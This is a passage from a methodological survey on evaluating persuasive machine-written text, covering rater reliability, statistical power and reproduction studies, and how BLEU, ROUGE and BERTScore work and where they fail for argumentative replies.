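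Wong and Paritosh tested the formula on a well-known set of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity of meaning. They collected 13 new ratings per pair from crowd workers, then did the whole thing again, and compared the averages from the two rounds. With one rater from each round the reliability was 0.574, and with all 13 it was 0.940. The formula tracked the whole curve closely when they gave it only two ratings per pair. A researcher can therefore run a small pilot, estimate $R_1$, and work out how many raters the full study needs:

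$$k=\frac{R_k}{1-R_k}\cdot\frac{1-R_1}{R_1}$$

*PainterBench* (2026), which tests how creatively language models draw, sets a target reliability of 0.75 for the average of several raters' scores. One existing set of drawings has a single-rater reliability of 0.39 for creativity, so five raters would be enough to reach the target. If single-rater reliability were 0.2, it would take twelve.

The formula also implies a limit on how well any automatic metric can correlate with a panel's ratings. Even a metric that exactly matched the average opinion of everyone who might have rated the texts would have a correlation of only about $\sqrt{R_k}$ with one panel's averages, because those averages are inexact. For three raters at $R_1$ = 0.2, that ceiling is 0.65. A metric with a measured correlation of 0.30 would then have a correlation of about 0.46 with the wider group's opinion (0.30 divided by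 0.65). A weak correlation between a metric and human ratings is therefore partly due to the panel's inexact averages. A correlation close to zero stays close to zero after this correction, since 0.05 becomes only 0.08.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) computes these ceilings for three experts and five crowd workers who scored coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Single crowd workers had reliabilities of 0.48 to 0.50 on all four qualities, while single experts ranged from 0.45 on relevance to 0.90 on consistency. The ceilings were between 0.85 and 0.98, high enough for a good metric to show strong agreement with the ratings. The raters did not score persuasiveness, and the low alphas above suggest that its ceilings are often much lower.

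A high $R_k$ applies only to raters of the same kind. *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (2023) explains that textbooks justify the formula by assuming that the averaged parts are equivalent, while others argue that drawing them at random from a large pool is enough. For ratings, the pool is whoever the researchers could have recruited, so the scores of three graduate students predict only how three more such students would score the texts.

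### Small differences between systems

Reliability is about the scores of individual texts, but most studies test whether one system writes better than another. That requires enough texts as well as enough raters. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of all people prefer system B to system A. A study of 100 people will find a statistically significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a study of 25 people will find one only about 30% of the time. Significant results from such small studies also tend to exaggerate the preference, because with so few people only an unusually lopsided sample counts as significant.

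Card and colleagues collected 117 comparisons, all based on scale ratings, between a new system and its best rival, from 41 papers at a leading conference in 2019. In 69% of the comparisons, raters judged 100 texts or fewer, and each text usually got three ratings. Card and colleagues then simulated studies of this size, using several large sets of real ratings to estimate how much raters and texts vary. With three raters, 100 texts and the variation found in most of those sets, a study had too little power to detect a true gap smaller than a fifth of the scale, which is 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

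Hua and Wang's study used three judges and only 30 posts. The two programs differed by 0.8 points in grammaticality and by 0.4 in both informativeness and relevance. If judges and posts vary as much as they do in most of Card and colleagues' datasets, a study of that size would usually fail to detect a true gap of 0.4.

More texts cannot make up for too few raters. Suppose the same $m$ raters read $n$ replies from each of two systems. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the measured gap, is

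$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n\,m}}$$

where $\sigma_t$ is how much the gap varies from one message to another, $\sigma_r$ is how much it varies from one rater to another, and $\sigma_e$ is the remaining scatter. The table uses invented values on a five-point scale: a true gap of 0.3 points, with $\sigma_t$ = 1.0, $\sigma_r$ = 0.4 and $\sigma_e$ = 1.2.

| Raters | Replies per system | Standard error | True gap, in standard errors |
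|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 0.32 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.26 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.14 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 3.1 |

A study has an 80% chance of detecting the gap if the gap is about 2.8 standard errors wide, which only the last design achieves. With three raters, going from 100 replies to 1,000 hardly helps, because $\sigma_r^2/m$ does not shrink. Twenty raters on 100 replies need fewer ratings than three raters on 1,000 and estimate the gap much more precisely. Card and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from simulations and recommended more raters per text in particular.

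### What studies do

Researchers rarely use that many raters. Van der Lee and colleagues looked at 89 papers from two 2018 conferences. Only 55% of those with a human evaluation gave the number of raters, and the median was four. The median number of texts was 100. One paper in eight reported a coefficient of agreement, mostly between 0.3 and 0.5.

Mei and colleagues examined 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 and found a median of three raters and 170 texts. Reporting agreement has become much more common, and about half of the papers with more than one rater now do so. But only 9% of the papers report any statistical measure of confidence, and none used a power calculation to decide how many texts to rate. Some studies use larger panels, such as *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues, 2026), which kept about 10 to 20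 valid ratings for each summary or translation.

Reporting only raw agreement can hide a lot, as in a study of replies to hate speech. In *Consolidating Strategies for Countering Hate Speech Using Persuasive Dialogues*, Saha and Srihari (2024) trained a small language model to answer hateful messages, guiding it with labels such as the personality trait the reply should express or the kind of reasoning it should use. Raters scored nine versions, including one without labels. Two workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each reply for argumentativeness from 1 to 5. The instructions told them to consider whether the reply would convince them, so this was largely a rating of perceived persuasiveness. They also answered yes or no on whether the reply was fluent and whether it contained a hallucination, meaning a false fact or an illogical claim.

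Saha and Srihari report that the two raters agreed in 78% of cases on argumentativeness, 90% on hallucination and 97% on fluency. They give no chance-corrected coefficient, but their average scores allow a rough estimate of chance agreement. Fluency scores average 0.984 across the versions. Two raters who each marked 98.4% of replies as fluent at random would agree on about 97% of them, so the agreement on fluency is no better than chance. The same is true of hallucination, where about 5% of the marks flagged a reply and random marking at that rate gives 90% agreement.

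If the two raters disagreed on 10% of the replies, those disagreements produced "hallucinated" marks equal to 5% of all marks, which is nearly all the "hallucinated" marks they gave. The raters therefore almost never flagged the same reply, assuming that the published scores are plain averages of both raters' marks and that each version had about the same number of replies. Saha and Srihari judged the version that combined personality and reasoning labels best overall. Its hallucination score was 0.03, against 0.06 for the version without labels, but that difference depends almost entirely on replies that only one rater flagged. Both versions scored 3.80 on argumentativeness.

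The 78% for argumentativeness can't be checked in this way without one more number, because chance agreement depends on how the raters spread their answers over the scale. If 75% of the marks were 4 and 25% were 3, the average would be 3.75, close to the published scores, and kappa would be 0.41. If 5% of the marks were 1, 10% were 2, 20% were 3, 35% were 4 and 30% were 5, the average would also be 3.75, but kappa would be 0.70.

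### Repeating the evaluations

The most direct way to find out what a small panel can establish is to repeat the study with other people. ReproHum, a British-funded project, had laboratories in several countries re-run published human evaluations of computer-written text, one rated quality at a time. The laboratories followed the original instructions as closely as they could without talking to the original researchers. The annual ReproNLP exercises collected the results. In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) describe the most recent round, which they expect to be the last.

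They measure the distance between the original and repeated scores with a coefficient of variation, which is the spread of the scores relative to their average, corrected for small samples. They count a value up to about 10 as good, up to about 30 as medium, and anything higher as poor. They also check whether the repeat puts each pair of systems in the same order. The 2025 round covered six original evaluations:

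| What people judged | Raters (original, then repeats) | Variation | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| How informative a summary is | 7, 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Which of two paraphrases is closer in meaning | not known, 120, 120 | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| How readable a question about a children's story is | 5, 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a sentence keeps its meaning after a change of style | 6, 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
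| Which of two summaries is better overall | 4, 4, 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Whether a scientific definition contains errors | 2, 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

For the children's stories, the repeat gave every system a lower score than the original (one fell from 4.71 to 3.85 on a five-point scale) but left their order unchanged. In the change-of-style evaluation, the order changed too. The system that came first in the original, with 90 out of 100, came last in the repeat, with 46.

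Over the three rounds from 2023 to 2025, Belz and colleagues list 26 evaluations that were repeated at least once. Variation was under 10 for eight of them, between 10 and 30 for 13, and above 30 for five. All but one of the evaluations with seven or more raters had a variation below 23. Variation was also lower when raters compared texts than when they scored them directly, averaging about 16 against 23.

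These patterns are only suggestive, because the designs differ in several ways at once. A small panel can still give repeatable results. One study, with three raters in the original and in each repeat, came in under 10 on all three of its qualities, using a scale of just three points. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated another evaluation, which ranked three explanations for each of 40 fact-checks, and its results supported the original conclusions. None of the 26 evaluations asked about persuasiveness, on which raters agree less than on most of the qualities that were tested, so these results probably overstate how well ratings of persuasive text would hold up.

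### Is disagreement noise?

Researchers differ on what low agreement means. Some see it as noise from vague instructions, tired raters and people who click through a survey to get paid, so they recommend training raters, dropping the careless ones and averaging the remaining ratings. Others think much of the disagreement reflects real differences between readers. Researchers who study persuasion have more reason than most to take that possibility seriously, because a text can convince one reader and annoy another, and that difference is part of what they set out to measure.

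There is good evidence that some disagreement between raters is noise rather than a difference in taste, because they disagree even when a question has a correct answer. In the ReproNLP evaluation of scientific definitions, people could look up the facts online, yet the share of one system's definitions that both raters marked as wrong rose from 16% in the original to 57% in the repeat. Raters also contradict themselves. Pham and colleagues had people rate each text on about 20 pairs of opposite adjectives and included two of the pairs twice. They dropped responses that were too inconsistent, along with those from anyone who finished a ten-minute survey in four minutes or less. Saha and Srihari warned their raters that they would exclude anyone who gave different scores to identical replies.

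At first sight, Wong and Paritosh's result also supports this view. Single raters agreed only moderately about the word pairs, but averaging the ratings of 13 people gave scores that a second panel reproduced almost exactly. Wong and Paritosh suggest that averaging could also produce reliable data on subjective questions such as emotion and toxicity, where single raters will never agree closely.

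That argument is weak because the formula's error term, $\sigma^2_E$, contains everything that raters do not share, including firm, considered differences of opinion. In an invented example, everyone gives one reply to a post against cycling 3 out of 5. Half the readers give a second reply 5, and the other half, who drive to work, give it 1. Both replies average 3, and any large panel drawn from the same population will reproduce both averages. The averages are reliable, but they hide the split between readers, which is the most useful fact about the second reply. A stable average is therefore no evidence that the disagreement among raters was noise.

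Van der Lee and colleagues report an argument by Amidei and others that strict agreement thresholds are a mistake because people naturally interpret language differently, and that low agreement can be highly informative for someone looking for problems in a text. They also cite evidence that expert judgements only partly predict those of ordinary readers, which is hard to explain if disagreement is just carelessness. The opposing argument is that this reasoning lets any careless study present noise as a diversity of views. Van der Lee and colleagues partly concede this, warning that low agreement on quality is also a sign that the results may not generalise to a wider readership. Mei and colleagues, drawing on work by Fleisig and others, note that an agreement coefficient cannot distinguish real subjectivity from unclear instructions.

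A study can separate stable personal opinion from noise by having the same people rate the same texts twice. Suppose that, after removing differences in overall strictness, two different raters' scores correlate at 0.2, but a single rater's two scores for the same text correlate at 0.6. Then 20% of the variation is common to all raters, another 40% (the difference between the two figures) is stable personal opinion, and the remaining 40% is noise. If the second correlation were also about 0.2, the disagreement between raters would be almost all noise. Raters who remember their first answers will inflate the second correlation, so the sessions have to be far enough apart for them to forget.

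Researchers can also compare groups of raters. *Are LLMs Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, 2024) uses 304 arguments that two postdoctoral researchers and a doctoral student had scored on 15 qualities, such as relevance, credibility and emotional appeal. A group of 108 undergraduates also rated the arguments. With ratings like these, a researcher can check whether the undergraduates agree with one another but not with the experts. If so, the two groups are reading the arguments differently, and training the undergraduates to match the experts would remove the evidence of that difference.

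The wording of the question also affects what disagreement means. When raters predict how an audience will react, as in *SAD*, the audience's actual reaction is the right answer, so it makes sense to average the raters' guesses. When raters report whether they themselves were convinced, as Saha and Srihari's did, opposite answers can both be correct, and the average of two raters' answers may describe neither of them. For such questions, recording each rater's opinion on the topic before they read anything would help researchers check whether the people who already agreed with a reply were the ones who found it convincing.

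## What BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore compute

An automatic metric avoids one problem with human panels, because the same program always gives the same pair of texts the same score. But a repeatable score is useful only if it measures something relevant, which depends on how the score is calculated.

An invented example shows how the three metrics work. The task is to defend bike lanes, and the human-written reference is "bike lanes cut traffic deaths by a third". Reply A, "bike lanes raise traffic deaths by a third", argues for the wrong side. Reply B, "shops on such streets gain customers", is a reasonable argument for the right side, but it is about trade rather than safety.

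### BLEU

Researchers at IBM developed BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", in 2001 to score machine translations. It measures precision, or how much of the machine's text also appears in the reference. It compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and the usual version, BLEU-4, uses runs of one to four words.

1. For each n from 1 to 4, count the n-grams in the reply that also occur in the reference, and divide by the number of n-grams in the reply. This gives the precision $p_n$. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, a rule known as clipping. Without clipping, the reply "a a a a a a a a" would have a perfect single-word precision, because "a" occurs in the reference. With it, the precision is 1/8.
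2. Take the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product.
3. Multiply by a brevity penalty, BP, if the reply is shorter than the reference. Precision alone would favour very short replies.

If the reply has $c$ words and the reference has $r$,

$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\mathrm{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},\qquad \mathrm{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\ge r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c<r\end{cases}$$

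For example, every n-gram in the four-word reply "bike lanes cut traffic" occurs in the eight-word reference, so all four precisions are 1. The brevity penalty is $e^{1-8/4}$, which lowers the BLEU score to 0.37.

For reply A the counts are:

| n | n-grams in reply A | Also in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 7/8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 5/7 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3/6 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |

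The product of the four precisions is 1/8, and its fourth root is 0.59. Reply A and the reference both have eight words, so there is no brevity penalty and A's BLEU score is 0.59. Reply B scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

The reply "bike lanes reduce traffic deaths by a third" also gets a BLEU score of 0.59, although it means the same as the reference. Like A, it differs from the reference by one word, and BLEU treats all mismatched words alike.

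In BLEU, shared single words are meant to measure adequacy, or how well a translation keeps the meaning, and longer shared runs of words are meant to measure fluency. Both measures fail in these examples, since A shares seven words in eight with the reference but reverses its claim, and B is fluent but shares no runs with the reference.

A geometric mean is zero if any of its parts is zero, so BLEU penalizes single sentences heavily. According to NLTK's *BLEU Score*, the documentation for a widely used free language toolkit, the function returns 0 if any length of n-gram has no match. The reply "cycle tracks reduce road fatalities by a third" is a good paraphrase of the reference but shares no run of four words with it, so its BLEU-4 score is 0.

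Researchers get around this in two ways. Some use smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small values. There are at least seven smoothing methods, so two sentence-level BLEU scores may differ only because of the method. The original approach adds up the matches over a whole test set before dividing. Reply A and the "cycle tracks" reply score 0.59 and 0 separately, an average of 0.30. Counted together, they have 10 matching words out of 16, 7 matching pairs out of 14, 4 matching triples out of 12 and 2 matching runs of four out of 10, which gives 0.38. BLEU is therefore a measure of whole test sets, and using it to score one reply is an adaptation.

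### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 to score automatic summaries. A summary can easily leave out something important, so the emphasis was on recall, which is how much of the reference also appears in the machine's text. ROUGE-N uses n-grams of one chosen length. ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs. Most researchers now report the F1 score, which combines recall $R$ and precision $P$:

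$$R=\frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the reference}},\qquad P=\frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the reply}},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Reply A and the reference each have eight words and share seven, so the reply's ROUGE-1 recall, precision and F1 are all 0.875. The choice among these three measures matters when the lengths differ. A 40-word reply that contains all eight words of the reference has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33.

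ROUGE-L replaces the number of matching n-grams in these formulas with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For reply A, that is the seven words "bike lanes traffic deaths by a third", so ROUGE-L is also 0.875.

The table gives F1 for both ROUGE scores, and BLEU-4 without smoothing, for six replies.

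| Reply | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "bike lanes raise traffic deaths by a third" | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.59 |
| B: "shops on such streets gain customers" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "bike lanes reduce traffic deaths by a third" | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.59 |
| "cycle tracks reduce road fatalities by a third" | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| "traffic deaths cut bike lanes by a third" | 1 | 0.625 | 0 |
| "bike lanes cut traffic deaths by a third you idiot" | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

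The fifth reply is nonsense but gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score because ROUGE-1 ignores word order. The sixth is the reference with an insult added, yet it scores higher on every metric than the polite version with "reduce".

ROUGE scores also depend on settings that researchers rarely report. Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, reviewed 2,834 papers that use ROUGE and found that only 5% listed the settings and 20% gave enough detail to reproduce the scores. He then scored one simple method of summarising news articles under different settings. Reporting recall instead of F1 raised its ROUGE-1 score by 10.88 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Stemming, which shortens words so that "lane" matches "lanes", added 1.68. The five best models on the same task were only 0.50 points apart on average.

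Grusky tested 17 ROUGE packages against the original program and found scoring errors in all but one. Two papers that both report "ROUGE-L" may therefore have computed different things, even if each program always gives the same score for the same text.

### BERTScore

BLEU and ROUGE give no credit for synonyms. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *BERTScore* with the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". They designed BERTScore to give partial credit for similar but not identical words.

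BERTScore uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained to predict hidden words in a text. BERT turns each word, or piece of a rare word, into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the standard version. The vector depends on the rest of the sentence, so "cut" has one vector in "cut traffic deaths" and another in "cut the cake". BERTScore measures the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

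The program then matches every word in the reply to the most similar word in the reference, and averages those similarities to get precision. To get recall, it matches every word in the reference to the most similar word in the reply. If $x_i$ are the vectors of the reference's words and $y_j$ those of the reply's words, all scaled to length 1, and there are $m$ and $k$ of them,

$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\, x_i\cdot y_j,\qquad P=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_i\, x_i\cdot y_j,\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

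Some invented similarities show how BERTScore treats the two replies. Suppose that A's seven shared words each match their counterpart at 0.97 (slightly below 1, because one neighbouring word has changed) and that "raise" matches "cut" at 0.80. A's precision, recall and F1 are then all $(7\times0.97+0.80)/8$, or 0.95. B shares no words with the reference, but BERTScore still matches each word to its nearest neighbour, and "streets" is close to "lanes". If those matches average 0.60 for B's words and 0.56 for the reference's words, B's F1 is 0.58. B no longer scores zero, but A still scores much higher.

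B's 0.58 indicates less similarity than it seems to, because unrelated sentences also get fairly high scores. Zhang and colleagues made a million pairs of random sentences for each language and model, and used their average score as a baseline $b$. The rescaled score is $(F_1-b)/(1-b)$, which is usually between 0 and 1. One English-to-German translation system scored 0.867 before rescaling and 0.656 after, which implies a baseline of about 0.61. If the baseline for A and B were 0.50, A would get 0.90 and B 0.16. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the replies, but a reader needs to know whether a paper rescaled its scores.

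Researchers also choose which language model to use and which of its layers supplies the vectors. For English, Zhang and colleagues recommend the 24-layer version of RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, with vectors from layer 17. They picked the layers whose scores best matched human ratings of translations from 2016. So although BERTScore was not trained on ratings, its recommended settings are tuned to translation.

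BERTScore has an optional setting that gives more weight to rare words. A word's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of reference texts that contain it. In a test set about bike lanes, "bike" and "lanes" would get almost no weight.

### Why reply A keeps a high score

BERTScore averages over words, so a lower similarity between "raise" and "cut" would not reduce reply A's score much. Even if the similarity were 0, the other seven words would keep the average at about 0.85. The score would fall further only if changing "cut" to "raise" also shifted the other words' vectors a good deal, which is possible in principle because every vector depends on the whole sentence.

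In practice, it doesn't seem to happen enough. A language model learns from the company that words keep, and opposites such as "great" and "terrible" turn up in much the same sentences, so their vectors are close together. Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, tested this with 100 restaurant reviews. They changed one word in each review, in one version without affecting the sentiment and in another so as to reverse it. The average scores for the two versions differed by at most 3 points out of 100 on each of the three metrics in the title. (METEOR is another overlap metric, which also accepts synonyms.)

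One review began "Their pizza is the best". Replacing "best" with "worst" still gave scores of 0.73 on BLEU and 0.86 on BERTScore. Replacing "crusted" with "layer" later in the same sentence, which doesn't change the opinion, gave 0.76 and 0.90.

Their examples from real tweets include a pair much like replies A and B. A mistranslation that turned "happiness" into "anger" got a BERTScore of 0.89, while a correct translation that began "My love is like clouds" instead of "Sweetie like clouds" got 0.52. These two cases were hand-picked, and on the tweets originally written in English, the average BERTScore did fall steadily as the sentiment errors got worse.

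BERTScore often misses factual errors too, and facts matter as much as sentiment in an argument. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 translations from most to least similar to their references. One translation said "English" where the reference said "German language". It ranked 558th by human ratings and 131st by BERTScore. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" moved BERTScore by 0.28%. On *DEMETR* (2022), a set of deliberately damaged translations, BERTScore has a sensitivity of 0.044 to wrong numbers and 0.33 to lowercasing the whole sentence.

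BERTScore's contextual vectors carry some information about word order. Zhang and colleagues tested the metrics on 667 question pairs, many of which differ only by two swapped words, as in "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". The test measures how often a metric scores a true paraphrase higher than a false one, so guessing would get 0.5. BLEU got 0.53, ROUGE-L 0.54 and BERTScore 0.69, which means BERTScore still ranked the false paraphrase higher in about three comparisons out of ten.

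Negation is a known weakness of BERT. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, describe earlier experiments in which BERT completed sentences the same way with and without "not". They tried to fix the problem in BLEURT, a metric that uses BERT and learns from human ratings of translations. They trained a small version of it on rated translations and on sentence pairs, half of them negations and half paraphrases. On *DEMETR*, its sensitivity was 0.93 for negated sentences and 0.38 for antonyms, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for a standard version of BLEURT.

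So training can reduce this fault, and a metric trained this way would probably score A lower. It would not fix B's low score, which has a different cause.

### The assumption that good texts resemble the reference

All three metrics give a text a higher score the closer it is to a reference text. This is a reasonable way to measure quality in translation but not in arguments, where the reference is only one of many good answers. For example, someone can defend bike lanes by pointing to safety, trade, air quality, children's independence or the cost of parking.

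If a system and a reference writer each choose at random from ten equally good lines of argument, they will choose differently nine times in ten, and the overlap will be low however well the system writes. Any correlation between score and quality must then come mostly from the one case in ten where the arguments match. A system that happens to favour the reference writers' arguments will score higher than an equally persuasive one that doesn't.

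Overlap is a poor guide to persuasiveness because a few words can ruin an argument. An insult like "you idiot", an error in the key statistic or a sneer in the opening line may take up only a few words, but each could be enough to lose the reader. The metrics average over n-grams or words, so such a slip lowers the score only slightly. A careful human writer, by contrast, spends most effort on the few words that could offend or mislead.

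The formulas also have no term for the audience, since their only inputs are the two texts. A reply gets the same score whether its reader is a shopkeeper who fears losing parking spaces or a parent who cycles to school, though Reply B would probably interest the shopkeeper more than the reference would. Such a metric could at best match the average reader's opinion.

The reference may carry some of this information indirectly. If its writer knew the audience and chose the argument accordingly, a reply that resembles it would reflect some of that judgement. This is plausible when a skilled campaigner wrote the reference for one particular reader, but much less so when the reference is whatever someone happened to post under the same message on a forum.

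### What the metrics were first tested on

IBM's researchers validated BLEU on machine translation. On translations from the American government's 1994 and 2001 evaluations, BLEU agreed very closely with human judgements of machine systems, but much less well with judgements of professional translators' work. It was best at separating bad translations from better ones and much worse at distinguishing between good ones. This matters for persuasive text from current language models, which is nearly always competent.

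Turian, Shen and Melamed (2003) criticised the early results for translation in *Evaluation of Machine Translation and its Evaluation*. They found that a plain F-measure on single words, which is close to ROUGE-1 F1, correlated better with human judgements than the more elaborate metrics proposed shortly before. They also complained that inconsistent human judgements limited what anyone could learn about metrics.

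Lin tested ROUGE on summaries, where the source document restricts what a good text can contain, though less tightly than in translation.

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 351 translation systems and 12 photo captioning systems. It matched human scores of individual translations clearly better than BLEU did. For German to English, the Kendall correlation with human scores was 0.55 for BERTScore and 0.42 for BLEU, and for Chinese to English it was 0.26 and 0.18. BERTScore had less room to improve on BLEU in scoring whole systems, because BLEU's Pearson correlations with human scores were already above 0.95 for most language pairs.

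The captions are the closer parallel to persuasive text, because people can describe a photograph in many acceptable ways. Each photograph had about five reference captions. Across the 12 systems, BLEU had a correlation of −0.02 and ROUGE-L 0.09 with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human's. For BERTScore, the correlation was 0.32 for F1, which the paper recommends in general, 0.89 for recall and −0.11 for precision.

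These figures are uncertain because they cover so few systems, but they suggest that word-overlap metrics can fail almost completely when there are many right answers, even with several references. They also show that the best version of BERTScore varies by task, so a researcher who applies it to a new kind of text needs human ratings of that kind of text to choose a version.

Researchers often skip this step. *Re2* (2025), a dataset of peer reviews and rebuttals, uses BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, although rebuttals are meant to change reviewers' minds. *COMPASS* (2026), a system that checks AI agents' behaviour against legal and ethical requirements, uses BERTScore on the grounds that it agrees with human judgements more closely than BLEU or ROUGE does. Zhang and colleagues found this for the tasks they tested, but it may not hold for others. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) warns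 that metrics based on vectors may do no better than word-counting ones on tasks that require a grasp of context and factual accuracy.

### When overlap scores are worth using

The best argument for overlap scores is that their designers never meant them to compare one sentence with one reference. BLEU allows several references, and an n-gram counts if it occurs in any of them. A second reference for the bike-lane task might be "shops on streets with bike lanes gain customers". Reply B shares five words with it, all in the same order, so its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores rise from 0 to 0.71 if the researcher keeps the better of the two comparisons. Its BLEU-4 score stays at 0, because it shares no run of three words with the new reference. Reply A still gets 0.875, because adding references never lowers a score. More references therefore reduce the penalty for an unexpected argument but not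 the reward for a reversed one.

Averaging over many texts helps too. Coughlin (2003) compared 124 human evaluations of machine translation with automatic scores and found that BLEU closely tracked human judgements when the test sets were large enough or the same for every system. She was surprised that this held even with a single reference. But averaging removes only random error. If a system tends to use arguments about trade and the reference writers preferred safety, its score will be too low on a test set of any size.

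Coughlin suggests that BLEU matched human ratings closely partly because evaluators who lack context or expertise fall back on strategies much like counting shared n-grams. If she is right, the match may not carry over to persuasive text, because its raters usually see no reference to compare it with.

Some persuasive tasks have few right answers. An advertisement may have to state the product's name, price and closing date, and a reply to a false claim may have to repeat the correction in a fact-check. Overlap with the required text is then a sensible test of whether the system included it, though it is weak evidence of whether the rest is convincing. Overlap scores can also detect gross failures. The three metrics Saadany and Orăsan tested gave far lower scores to meaningless sentences than to the other altered versions, even though they could not distinguish a reversed opinion from a harmless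 change. A sudden fall in scores after a change to a model is a good reason to read some of its output.

### Which text the reply is compared with

The same formulas work on any two texts, and researchers also use them for several comparisons that don't involve a reference answer. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) describes the family of metrics that includes BERTScore as measuring similarity to "the context or reference", which are very different things to compare a text with.

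| Compared with | What high overlap shows | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A reference answer | The reply resembles one good answer | Other good answers score low |
| The message it answers | The reply uses the message's words | A copy of the message scores 1 |
| A text the system had to rewrite | The system kept the content | An unchanged copy scores 1 |
| The system's other outputs | The system repeats itself | Varied nonsense looks better than useful repetition |

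Suppose the bike-lane replies answer the message "bike lanes are a waste of road space". Reply A has three words in common with it ("bike", "lanes" and "a"), so its ROUGE-1 score against the message is 0.375. Reply B has none and scores 0, although "such streets" refers to streets with bike lanes. A reply that repeats the message word for word gets the highest possible score. Cima and colleagues used this comparison to measure the relevance of counterspeech. A moderate score probably indicates that a reply is on topic, but a higher one may just mean that the reply quotes more of the message, which is a drawback when the message is abusive.

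Rewriting tasks usually need two comparisons, one with a person's rewrite and one with the original text. *LEWIS* (2021) presents a program that changes the style of a sentence while keeping its content. It reports BLEU and BERTScore against a person's rewrite, and the same two scores against the original sentence, called Self-BLEU and Self-BERTScore. A separate classifier checks whether the style has changed, which is essential because a program that returned the original untouched would get a perfect Self-BLEU. Models that rewrite a passage to make it more persuasive, like those Pauli and colleagues tested, also need a separate check. Overlap with the original can show that the rewrite kept the content, but only people or some other test can show that it became more convincing.

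Other researchers use the name Self-BLEU for the overlap between a system's own outputs. A high score is bad because it means the system gives nearly the same reply to every message, a fault that comparison with references can easily miss. Hua and Wang used a list of stock phrases to detect such repetition, but overlap between outputs would reveal it without a list. Self-BLEU needs no reference and makes no assumption about which argument is right, so it avoids the problem seen with reply B. But a system could lower its score by writing something different and irrelevant every time.

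## Studies that compare overlap scores with human ratings

Researchers in several studies had people rate persuasive replies and then scored the same replies against reference texts. Most used counterspeech, one used counter-arguments, and none included advertisements. The correlations between overlap scores and ratings of individual replies mostly fall between −0.25 and 0.35, and even their sign can depend on the metric and on which replies the researchers pool.

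### Single replies

The largest test is by Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *CSEval*. They collected 7,926 replies to about 2,200 hateful messages from five systems. Three were smaller models that learned from examples of counterspeech, and the other two were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Five experts, who had all published or written theses on hate speech, scored the replies on four qualities:

- relevance, from 1 to 5;
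- coherence, from 1 to 5, meaning that the reply gives specific, evidence-based arguments against the prejudice in the message;
- aggressiveness, from 1 to 5, where a lower score is better;
- suitableness for posting unedited, from 1 to 3.

None of these criteria is persuasiveness itself, though suitableness includes the reply's likely effect on the listener. The table gives Spearman correlations between each metric and the experts' scores, with each reply as one data point.

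| Metric | Relevance | Coherence | Suitableness | Aggressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| BLEU-4 | −0.09 | −0.25 | −0.11 | 0.16 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.22 | −0.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.16 |
| BERTScore | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

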